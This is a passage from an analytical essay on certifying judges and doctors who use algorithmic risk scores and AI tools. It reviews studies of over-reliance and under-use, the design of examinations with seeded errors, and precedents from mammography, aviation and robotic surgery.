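In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, so that courts could keep more low-risk offenders out of prison. A score below a cut-off led to a recommendation for an alternative such as probation, but judges could ignore the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

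Most of the published figures come from an earlier version of the study (2019). Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges paid attention to the score by comparing defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the defendants the tool recommended for diversion.

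To measure the overall effect, the researchers compared how sentencing changed for eligible defendants and for defendants the policy did not cover. Total imprisonment stayed the same, because harsher sentences for high scorers offset the leniency towards low scorers. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges imprison the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

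Age is part of the explanation. Young adults reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The policy raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. Full compliance with the tool would have raised it by 15 percentage points.

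These judges may have understood the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that sentencing also serves to punish and deter, and that a risk tool was not designed for all of these purposes. A course that persuaded judges to sentence young people strictly by risk would change their values, which no examiner has the authority to do.

Some of the leniency could still be a mistake, if judges underestimate how often young people reoffend. A course could help separate the two explanations by teaching judges the actual rates and leaving the decision to them. Judges who stay just as lenient are probably acting on their values, while those who change their sentences had probably misjudged the risk.

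Judges were also more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores, which cannot be defended in the same way. The scores did not measurably change racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence.

Judges may also reject a recommendation they believe is correct because they have no treatment place to offer, and a course on risk scores will not fix that shortage. Garrett and Monahan, who examine judges' use of risk assessment in *Judging Risk*, had surveyed Virginia's judges. Their 2018 article with Metz reported that a strong majority thought sentencing for these offences should take account of risk, but that a strong majority also rated the local alternatives to prison as inadequate at best.

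### Kentucky's new recommendations

Kentucky's experience shows how much judges' behaviour can change even when they learn nothing new about a defendant. Its courts used a checklist of 12 questions, worth up to 24 points. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and having no settled local address added 2. Judges saw only whether the total was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24).

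In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for people at low or moderate risk. Money bail is a sum that defendants must pay to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that in the months before the change, about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, for which the law made no recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in the low and moderate groups, although the method of calculating risk had not changed. Part of the rise occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30%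 to 40% in cases near the cut-off for high risk.

A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no open cases, convictions or missed court dates. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the label added no information, but lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the public can blame the judge, but nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Once the legislature had recommended release, it shared the blame. Virginia introduced risk scores for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, but sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest a similar explanation, that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to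 be lenient.

Alternatively, Kentucky's judges may simply have done what the legislature asked. In either case, the change had little to do with understanding the tool. A state that wants different decisions may achieve more by rewriting the recommendation than by training judges.

An earlier version of Albright's study (2024) reported that the recommendation helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to it. The 2025 version does not list this among its main results. Megan Stevenson, quoted in The Intercept (2020), gives a different account of Kentucky research, saying that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. If she is right, a court could replace the label with a rearrest rate or teach judges what the label means. Neither would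 do much about differences between areas in how judges respond to the recommendation.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) investigated whether judges are right to overrule a score. They studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who see an algorithm's recommendation but often override it.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a strict judge who releases few people will see few of them rearrested. For a judge who releases 70% of defendants, they asked whether fewer would miss court or be rearrested if the algorithm had chosen which 70% to release. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But because the city assigns cases to judges almost at random, the researchers could use the results of lenient judges to estimate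 how similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random choices. On average, overriding raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Bail law in that city requires judges to consider only these risks, so a difference in values is a much less likely explanation for these results than for those in Virginia. These results are the best evidence that judges under-use an algorithm.

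The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as the rest but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the information in the score similarly but differed in how they used facts the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predict more. These judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

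In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out. This would be much more useful than a general warning, but they did not test it. The stronger judges may have a skill that is hard to teach, and other judges may not get the same results by copying the factors they say they use.

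Elections can also make judges follow the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, though their knowledge of the tool had stayed the same throughout. Missed court dates and arrests changed little.

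### The trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran the first randomised field trial of a risk score, giving judges the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and withholding it in others. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the results for 1,891 cases. When judges saw the assessment, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly harsh decisions did not differ significantly from those in cases where they did not see it.

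Judges would have made many of the same decisions without the assessment, so the 70% doesn't measure its influence. The result also doesn't rule out an effect. About 30% of defendants had each of the main outcomes, so a trial of this size, evenly split, could estimate a difference only to within about 4 percentage points either way.

A later analysis of the trial compared the judges' unaided decisions with the tool's recommendations. The tool made more mistakes than the judges, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who did not need it. Judges in Dane County were so often right to overrule it, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better to follow their own tool. Judges in the two places could not learn how far to trust a risk score from a single national course.

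Sometimes judges do not use risk tools at all. Dasha Pruss interviewed judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, which had introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2020, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it (*Ghosting the Machine*, 2023). Pruss attributes this mostly to how the courts were organised, not to individual judges' distrust of technology, so lessons meant to build trust would probably have changed little.

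### Over-reliance, under-use and values

The findings call for different remedies, and a course would address only some of them:

| Finding | Most likely explanation | What a course could do |
|---|---|---|
| Most overrides in the mid-Atlantic city were worse than the algorithm | Under-use | Show judges their own results and teach which extra facts matter |
| Pennsylvania's judges ignored the tool | Organisation of the courts | Very little |
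| Virginia's judges spared young defendants | Values, perhaps with some misjudgement of risk | Teach the reoffending rates and leave the choice to the judge |
| Virginia's judges were more lenient to white defendants with the same score | Unequal treatment | Perhaps make judges aware of the pattern |
| Kentucky's judges followed a new recommendation | Less blame, or obedience to the legislature | Very little |
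| Judges followed advice to detain before elections | Fear of blame | Very little |

The Wisconsin warnings were meant to prevent over-reliance, but these studies show little sign of it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges use the scores as a mental shortcut, citing the tool's declining influence in Virginia. But an average across thousands of cases can hide a few judges who defer too much, and the studies mostly cannot show which individual scores were wrong. Some of the surge in detentions before elections may reflect over-reliance, since judges accepted advice they would have rejected a few months later.

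On this evidence, a certificate that tested only whether judges resist wrong scores would address the less common problem. It could do harm in the mid-Atlantic city by encouraging judges to override the scores more often.

### What judges know about error rates

Judges have had to assess scientific evidence for decades. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. They should ask, among other things, whether the expert's theory can be tested and proved false, and how often the method is wrong. Many states adopted similar rules.

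Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state judges about these criteria in *Asking the Gatekeepers*. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. A judge has to understand error rates to interpret a risk score, yet most of these judges were willing to evaluate science without a clear understanding of them. The survey is 25 years old, and judges may know more now.

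Sentencing judges do not have to carry out this check. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test, but the justices did not consider the point because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. A judge can therefore see a score at sentencing that she might have to exclude from a trial.

### An economics course that changed rulings

The strongest evidence that a course can change judges comes from economics. Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of all federal judges attended the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, an intensive course of about two weeks. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, compared judges' rulings before and after they attended. The course admitted judges of all political backgrounds, mostly in the order in which they applied, so when each judge attended was partly due to chance.

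After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They also ruled more conservatively in economic cases, decided against regulators more often and imposed harsher criminal sentences. The judges chose to attend, so some may already have been changing their views. Even so, the study suggests that a short course can affect rulings for years. None of the experiments on AI training has shown as much.

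This is encouraging for supporters of training but also a reason for caution. Businesses and conservative foundations helped to pay for the institute, and its teaching moved the law in a direction that many of them favoured. The course changed rulings by teaching judges which costs and benefits to look for, without having to tell them how to decide a case.

Anyone who writes a compulsory course on risk scores would have similar influence. Suppose that 13 in 100 people with a certain score are arrested for a violent offence before trial. A teacher can state that as a fact, but whether it justifies jailing all of them is a moral and legal question, and labelling the score "high" already suggests an answer. A teacher who stresses the crimes that detention prevents will probably produce stricter judges than one who stresses the jobs and homes that defendants lose when they are jailed, even if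 both teach the same statistics.

A court could reduce this influence by testing judges only on facts, such as the rate behind each label, how the tool performs locally and what it leaves out. The court could publish the course material and have prosecutors, defence lawyers and statisticians review it before it is taught. The company that sells the tool should supply information but not write the lesson.

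None of the studies of risk scores described here trained judges, so they cannot show whether even a purely factual course would improve decisions. A large court could find out by training a randomly chosen half of its judges first. It could then ask all of them what rate each label stands for, and compare the two groups' overrides over the next year. Many courts already assign cases almost at random, so both groups would see similar defendants. The main difficulty would be finding enough judges. The mid-Atlantic study covered only 62, so several courts would probably have to take part.

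### Who could certify a judge?

The main objection to certifying judges is that it threatens their independence. Judges have to be free to rule against the government and powerful private interests, and whoever can fail a judge on an exam has some power over her.

Most of the obvious candidates to certify judges have a stake in the outcome. The executive branch prosecutes criminal cases and often also runs the risk tool. In Wisconsin, the Department of Corrections selected COMPAS and its staff prepare the reports, so if the department certified judges, it would be certifying the people who are supposed to check its work. The company that makes the tool has a financial interest in judges trusting it. A private institute might have donors with views about sentencing.

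Another difficulty is what to do with the cases of a judge who fails. A federal judge holds office for life unless Congress impeaches and removes her, so failing a test could not remove her. Moving her criminal cases to colleagues would add to their workload, and a county with a single judge might have nobody to take them. It would also give court administrators a way to choose who hears a case. Defendants she had already sentenced might ask for new hearings on the grounds that she had not understood the scores in their reports.

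Keeping the test results secret would prevent a defendant from finding out whether his judge understands the tool. But if the results are public, a failed test will come up in the next election campaign in states that elect judges, and the studies of bail suggest that such pressure changes decisions.

One reply from supporters is that the judiciary could run the scheme itself. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes how Brazil's National Council of Justice sets rules for AI in the country's courts, including a ban on predicting reoffending from personality traits. American courts are much less centralised, but New York's court system already requires judges to finish a course before they use generative AI, and Wisconsin's highest court imposed its warnings on every sentencing judge in the state. A scheme run by judges would protect them from the other branches of government,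 but an unpopular judge would still need protection from her own superiors, which would require examiners to mark exams without knowing whose they were.

A second reply is to restrict the tool instead of the judge. A judge who had not passed would keep all her cases but receive reports without the score, and would decide as judges did before these tools existed. The trial in Dane County shows that a court can withhold scores in selected cases. The court would also have to stop lawyers from mentioning the score, since the prosecutor in Loomis's case used his score in argument.

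Restricting access answers most of the independence objection, but it treats defendants unequally, because one might go before a judge who sees his low score while another with the same score goes before a judge who does not. How much this matters depends on whether the score improves decisions. In Dane County it had no detectable effect, so withholding it or certifying judges to use it would probably make little difference to defendants. Where the algorithm is better than most judges, as in the mid-Atlantic city, certification could be more useful, but barring judges who fail from seeing the score would deny help to the weakest decision-makers, who need it most.

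Abrahamson's proposal would require judges to assess the tool on the record instead of taking an examination. A higher court could then overturn a sentence that rested on a misunderstanding of the tool. Appeals are already the normal way to correct judges, so this would not give anyone new power over them. But a busy judge could paste the same paragraph into every ruling. Appeal courts would have to reject such boilerplate, and their judges would need to understand risk scores well enough to recognise it.

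## What an examination could measure, and how long a pass would stay valid

A certificate is useful only if people who pass the examination make fewer mistakes with the tool than people who fail would. Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026) stress in *Passing is not entrusting* that validity concerns how people interpret and use examination scores, rather than the questions themselves. For example, language models now pass medical licensing examinations, but those passes do not show that a model could take charge of a patient in shock.

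### Three kinds of test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests as ways to check whether an organisation meets the oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to over-trust AI. In an empirical test, the overseer works with the system for a set time while researchers record whether she detects wrong outputs and overrides them correctly. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can tick every box without effective oversight. Empirical tests need specialist staff, and results from one setting may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an empirical test when the checklist gives an unclear result.

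A knowledge quiz is quick to mark and can show whether a candidate would misread an AI tool's output, but it is much weaker evidence that she will notice when the output is wrong. In Skitka's flight simulator study, most of the students knew that the automated aid could fail but still followed its wrong instructions.

On a self-rating scale, people report how much they trust a tool or how carefully they check it. Their answers partly reflect their behaviour. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who accepted more wrong advice also tended to report following the AI more, but the correlation was 0.49, so the reports accounted for only about 24% of the variation in behaviour. Those participants had no reason to lie, whereas a candidate for a certificate would know which answers the examiner wanted. Confidence can also rise without any gain in skill. In *Overseeing Agents Without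 Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display made people more confident when checking an AI agent's work but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Only the third kind of test, in which candidates work through cases with seeded errors, measures over-reliance and under-reliance directly.

### What the candidate should know

Research offers little guidance on which skills to examine. In *Considering Clinician Competencies for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Tools*, Garvey, Thomas Craig and colleagues (2022) searched for American studies of the skills clinicians need to use AI. Of 3,476 records from 2009 to 2020, only four measured any aspect of clinicians' competence with a tool. None of the four described a new skill that clinicians had to learn, and only one mentioned training.

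*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review from November 2026, proposes a list of what doctors should know and do when they use an AI tool. A quiz could cover the tool's intended use, the meaning of its performance figures and the protection of patients' data. An examiner would need practical cases to test whether a doctor can recognise patients unlike those the tool was built for, interpret its uncertainty and detect implausible outputs. Records of the doctor's work would be the best way to check the remaining duties, such as explaining the AI's role to patients, documenting when she followed or overrode it, and reporting incidents. Nica and colleagues would add a supervised examination without AI, because an intensive-care doctor must be able to recognise a deteriorating patient unaided.

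Medical authors disagree about how well a doctor must understand the AI system. The obstetrics review compares AI with ultrasound, which doctors use safely without being engineers, and does not expect gynaecologists to become data scientists. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight increasingly requires technical skills, including an understanding of how models behave and fail.

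Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians’ roles and necessary levels of understanding*, found the same division among 15 German medical students interviewed in 2021. Some thought a doctor could rely on a tool if studies and regulators had established that it reduced harm, much as she does with other approved treatments. Others saw the doctor as an individual expert who must understand how the tool works to judge whether its advice suits a particular patient. Several combined the two views, and all of them wanted evidence of benefit first.

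The disagreement matters less for an examination than it seems to, because both sides want the doctor to know where the tool fails. In the earlier example of a tool that read adults' scans well and children's badly, the radiologist's advantage over the tool came entirely from knowing this. Understanding why a tool fails might also help with cases that nobody has tested. Examiners could find out by including technical questions in a trial version of the test. They would need to keep those questions only if candidates who answered them well also caught more seeded errors.

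### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a candidate is shown 20 seeded errors and catches 16. She scores 80%, but 20 is a small sample of the errors she might meet at work. The 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%, so she may miss as few as one error in twelve or as many as two in five.

If the pass mark is 16, a doctor whose true rate is 70% has about a 24% chance of passing, and a doctor whose true rate is 80% has about a 37% chance of failing. With 100 errors, the interval around a score of 80% would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

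A longer test is hard to arrange because good tools make few errors. If a tool errs in 5% of cases, a realistic test needs 400 cases to include 20 errors and 2,000 to include 100. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), radiologists took about three hours to read 100 mammograms. At that pace, 400 cases would take 12 hours and 2,000 would take 60. If the tool erred in only 1% of cases, even a test with 20 errors would take 60 hours.

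Researchers face the same difficulty even when they pool many doctors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians followed a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%, with an interval from 43% to 70%). Physicians who could not see the suggestions made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), so some of the 29 errors would probably have happened without the AI.

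### People find more when they expect more

An obvious way to shorten the test is to include more errors. Test sets for breast screening similarly include a high share of cancers. A typical set has 60 cases, of which about 20 show cancer, according to Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*. In real screening in rich countries, the rate is about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Look how far we have come*.

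Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers when a smaller share of the scans showed cancer. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of an American hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of the scans showed cancer. The hospital's radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that they or their colleagues had missed at work.

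The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. But candidates also know when they are sitting an examination, so an examiner should expect a similar gap whichever difference caused it. Rarity alone can produce such a gap. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time.

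People also overlook rare mistakes by machines. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 people monitor an automated search system for 40 minutes. The system missed one target and raised one false alarm. Only 34% caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. Participants who overlooked the failures trusted the system more afterwards, so the least watchful people would have looked the most satisfied with the tool on a self-rating.

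A test with many errors will therefore probably overstate how many a doctor catches at work. It could still identify weak candidates if everyone improves by a similar amount under test conditions. British breast screening offers some evidence on this. All its readers must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which issues 60 cases twice a year. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance*, describe PERFORMS results as an accurate reflection of real-life reading.

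Among 452 breast-screening readers in England, the correlation between cancer detection in the PERFORMS test and in real screening was only 0.18. Readers who had fallen below the test's minimum standard found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others. The test identified a weaker group but predicted little about any individual, partly because cancers are so rare that real detection rates are uncertain. PERFORMS has been refined for more than 30 years, and an AI examination would be unlikely to do much better without years of similar work.

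### Scoring the right advice that candidates reject

A candidate who rejects every output catches every seeded error, so the examiner also has to count the right outputs she rejects. The table shows three candidates on a 400-case test with 20 errors, assuming that each case has two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong output always gives the right one:

| Candidate | Wrong outputs caught, of 20 | Right outputs rejected, of 380 | Cases answered correctly |
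|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 20 | 380 | 20 (5%) |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 380 (95%) |
| Checks carefully | 16 | 19 | 377 (94%) |

The careful candidate's total accuracy is slightly lower than that of someone who accepts every output without looking at the cases, so total accuracy is a poor pass mark as well. If accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, her mistakes count as 59 units of harm, compared with 200 for the candidate who accepts everything and 380 for the one who rejects everything. Examiners have to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake before they set a pass mark, and the weights will differ between a tool that detects tumours and one that suggests appointment times.

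Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as a signal detection task, which suggests a way to separate skill from general suspicion. Psychologists measure the skill with a figure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A candidate who rejects wrong and right outputs equally often has a d′ of 0, however many she rejects, and the careful candidate in the table has a d′ of about 2.5. The same formula works for cancers found and healthy scans wrongly flagged. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, false alarms rose from 20% at work to 27% in the test session, and d′ rose from about 1.4 to 1.8. The radiologists were more willing to flag scans in the session and perhaps also better at telling cancers from healthy scans, though with so few cases the difference in d′ could be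 due to chance.

Qenam and colleagues' study of 41 Australian readers who took test sets shows how a score that counts only detected cancers can mislead. Readers who later found more cancers in real screening had caught more in the test than the rest (a median of 92.5% compared with 85%) but had correctly cleared fewer healthy scans (66.5% compared with 83%). They also located tumours more precisely, so they were not simply flagging more scans. The two groups did not differ clearly on an overall measure of telling cancers from healthy scans, but an examiner who counted only cancers would have ranked the first group well ahead.

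An examination that penalized only over-reliance could teach candidates to ignore good tools. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people using a diagnostic aid did consistently worse than they would have with the best possible use of it, which fits a general tendency to under-use such aids.

### From passing to being trusted with patients

Nica and colleagues outline an intensive care examination in which the candidate first works through a case alone, to show what she can do unaided. She then receives an AI recommendation for the same case that deliberately includes a clinically serious error. Examiners mark whether she picks out the relevant findings, recognises the error, justifies her treatment plan and revises her decision appropriately. Some of the recommendations would have to be right, because candidates would soon learn to reject them all if the second stage always contained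 an error. Nica and colleagues say the proposal needs testing for validity, reliability and fairness before anyone uses it in an examination that decides careers.

They also argue that no single examination can justify trusting a doctor with critically ill patients. They would combine an examination with observation at work over time, after which supervisors would decide how much oversight the doctor needs for each task. With an AI tool, a hospital could have a colleague review a newly certified doctor's decisions before she uses the tool alone.

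Observation also has weaknesses. Supervisors differ in their standards, may be biased and often have little time to watch. They would also see few AI errors. If a tool errs in 5% of cases, a supervisor who watches 40 cases will see two errors on average and has a 13% chance of seeing none. The supervisor could learn a good deal about how the doctor explains the tool to patients or documents decisions, but very little about whether the doctor relies on it too much. The seeded test and the observation would therefore have to cover different parts of the competence list.

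### When a pass should expire

A pass can go out of date because the doctor's skills or the tool has changed. Airport security officers need recurrent training to keep spotting threats in X-ray images, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, and international regulations require it. Gaube and colleagues warn that using AI may erode the expertise doctors need to oversee it, because they get less practice working without it. Nobody seems to have measured how fast doctors lose the ability to catch AI errors, so any expiry date would be partly a guess.

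Software can change much faster than a doctor's skills. The obstetrics review notes that a chatbot's answers may change when its developer updates the model, and GPT-4's advice on one chest-pain case changed substantially within nine months. Langer and colleagues leave open how often organisations should repeat an empirical test and whether each update should trigger a new one.

Annual retesting, as in the Australian column's imagined licence, is simple to administer and would suit general knowledge such as how to interpret a predictive value, but it works poorly for a tool that changes. If a developer updates a tool every four months, a doctor will spend at least eight of the twelve months after her test using a version she wasn't tested on. A 12-hour test would also take nearly a quarter of the 50 hours a year that Australian doctors generally spend on continuing education.

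Tool-specific certificates could expire with each major update instead. To avoid retesting every doctor, a hospital could run the old examination cases through the new version. If the outputs stayed the same, existing passes would remain valid. If the tool now failed on a different kind of patient, doctors could take a short test on those cases alone. The check would take almost no clinical time, but it could miss new problems. A failure that affects one case in 500 has about a 45% chance of not appearing in 400 cases. Doctors who use several tools would also need several certificates.

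The third option is to test people continuously while they work. Many airports project pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of real luggage, and many countries require this. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the practice keeps screening officers alert and helps to identify those who detect too few threats. It also reports that some of the pictures look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. An officer might learn to recognise the fake pictures instead of the weapons.

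Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could similarly insert cases to audit their readers. To audit the use of an AI tool, a hospital would add scans of past patients with known diagnoses to the day's list, each with a wrong output attached. Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 scans a year and the tool errs on 5% of them. Adding 50 wrong outputs would keep errors almost as rare as usual, at about 5.5%. At the pace of the radiologists in Evans's test session, the 50 extra scans would take her about an hour and a half a year, far less than a 12-hour examination. The hospital would also have to insert old scans with correct outputs, or she could learn to distrust the output on any scan that looked out of place.

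If a radiologist caught 40 of 50 seeded errors in a year, the confidence interval for her true rate would run from 67% to 89%. If the tool were updated every four months, she would see only about 17 seeded errors per version, too few to decide whether she keeps her certificate. Ten radiologists together would see about 170. If they caught 80%, the interval would be roughly 73% to 85%, precise enough for the hospital to notice if its staff were coping badly with a new version. Monitoring is therefore better for deciding when a whole department needs retraining than whether one doctor should lose her certificate. Ordinary audits, which have no inserted cases, take even longer. In breast screening, it can take several years to collect enough cancers to classify a reader.

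Inserted cases require precautions. Evans and colleagues obtained the radiologists' consent, gave the scans fictitious names and kept the resulting reports out of official records. A hospital should never attach a false output to a current patient's scan.

Courts could not use this method, because a judge would notice an invented defendant at a bail hearing, and giving the judge a false score for a real defendant would be indefensible. Courts would have to rely on written exercises with planted errors. They could repeat the questions about what each label means whenever the tool changed or a new local study revised its rearrest rates.

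## What earlier certificates for users of specialised tools achieved and cost

Pilots, radiologists, surgeons and probation staff often have to qualify before they use a particular tool, and supporters of AI certificates can cite these requirements as precedents. Only some of the requirements include a test of the user, and few are backed by evidence of better results.

### Eight hours for a new kind of mammogram

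eCFR's *§ 900.12 Quality standards* sets the American requirements for doctors who interpret mammograms. A doctor normally needs a state medical licence, 60 hours of education in mammography, 240 examinations read under supervision, and either specialty certification or three months of training. She must then read 960 examinations every two years and earn 15 education credits every three years. She also needs at least eight hours of training in any new modality, such as three-dimensional mammography, before she interprets its images on her own.

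The eight-hour rule resembles a tool-specific AI requirement because it applies to qualified professionals who take up a new technology. They must train before using it, but they don't have to pass a test. Enforcement is strict. Inspectors visit every year, and regulators can fine a facility or suspend its certificate, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005). Inspectors also check that each facility has a system for comparing positive readings with pathology results, which shows whether a radiologist's suspicions were right.

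Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of the eight hours. The rule applies nationwide alongside many others on staff and equipment, which leaves no untrained group for comparison. The American radiologists in the experiment by Evans and colleagues presumably met these standards, yet they missed 30% of the cancers the researchers had added to their ordinary work. The volume requirement also gives limited practice with cancer. American screening typically finds about five cancers per 1,000 examinations, so a radiologist who reads 960 can expect to find about five.

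### Training for one type of aircraft

A type rating qualifies a pilot to command a particular type of aircraft. Pilots normally earn one by passing a practical test in that type. eCFR's *§ 61.31 Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* requires one for every large or jet-powered aeroplane. Pilots can take some of the test in a simulator, but eCFR's *§ 61.64 Use of a flight simulator and flight training device* requires the simulator to represent the type being tested. Because every jet needs a rating, researchers have no unrated jet pilots to compare with rated ones.

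The Mitsubishi MU-2, a twin-engine turboprop with unusual controls and a poor safety record, is a better test. Pilots needed no type rating to fly it, but in 2008 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made training on the model compulsory for all of them. AIN (2008) reported that the FAA had done this only once before for an aircraft that needed no type rating. Pilots had to train every year, and the programme included a check of their flying.

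In the 20 years before the rule, MU-2s had 80 accidents with 40 deaths, according to the Federal Register (2016). They had two fatal accidents between February 2009, when the rule took effect, and 2016. Aviation Safety's *Saving The MU-2* reports six American accidents, fatal or not, under the rule. At the earlier average of four a year, MU-2s would have had six accidents in 18 months.

Training probably contributed to the improvement, but the figures cannot show how much. The aircraft's record had already begun to improve after 1996. The rule also required a working autopilot for nearly all single-pilot flights, and some owners may have flown less or sold their aircraft to avoid the training.

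The rule also had a serious flaw. The FAA had written the flight manoeuvres into the regulation itself, including some incorrect airspeeds and a faulty procedure for demonstrating loss of control with one engine out. In 2012, it changed its general advice on stalls, in which a wing loses lift. It told pilots to concentrate on recovering, because trying to lose as little height as possible can cause a second stall. The MU-2 rule still told them to minimise the loss of height.

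The manufacturer asked for a correction in early 2012, and accident investigators asked for one in 2014, but the FAA did not fix the rule until September 2016. It then moved the detailed manoeuvres into guidance that it could revise more quickly, and kept the general standards in the regulation. A certificate for an AI tool would need the same arrangement, because many AI models stay in use for less than four years.

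### Credentialing for robotic surgery

Surgeons generally need their own hospital's approval to use a surgical robot. *Flight plan for robotic surgery credentialing*, a set of guidelines for gynaecologists published in 2014, took aviation as its model. It recommended limiting training to surgeons who do at least 20 major cases a year, using simulators, and starting with simple operations.

Hospitals' actual requirements were much looser. Huffman, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *Are current credentialing requirements for robotic surgery adequate to ensure surgeon proficiency?*, reviewed the policies of 42 American hospitals. Most required a course and proctored cases, in which an experienced surgeon watches the newcomer operate. The number of these cases averaged 3.2 and ranged from 1 to 10. To keep their privileges, surgeons needed an average of about seven robotic cases a year, and only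 11 policies limited the time between cases. Few policies described objective tests of skill or monitoring of patients' results.

Huffman and colleagues conclude that such policies are probably inadequate. They examined documents, not patients' outcomes, so they could not show that surgeons with ten proctored cases did better than surgeons with one. In surveys described in *Credentialing and Patient Safety in Robotic Gynecologic Surgery*, the share of senior gynaecologists who thought surgeons needed more than 20 cases to operate independently rose from 29% in 2013 to 70% in 2021, though most still reported a requirement of one to five cases.

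This is a warning for proposals that leave AI credentialing to each hospital with guidance from specialty societies, as Hashimoto and colleagues suggest. Hospitals that compete for surgeons and patients have reason to keep their thresholds low.

### Certifying the people who score offenders

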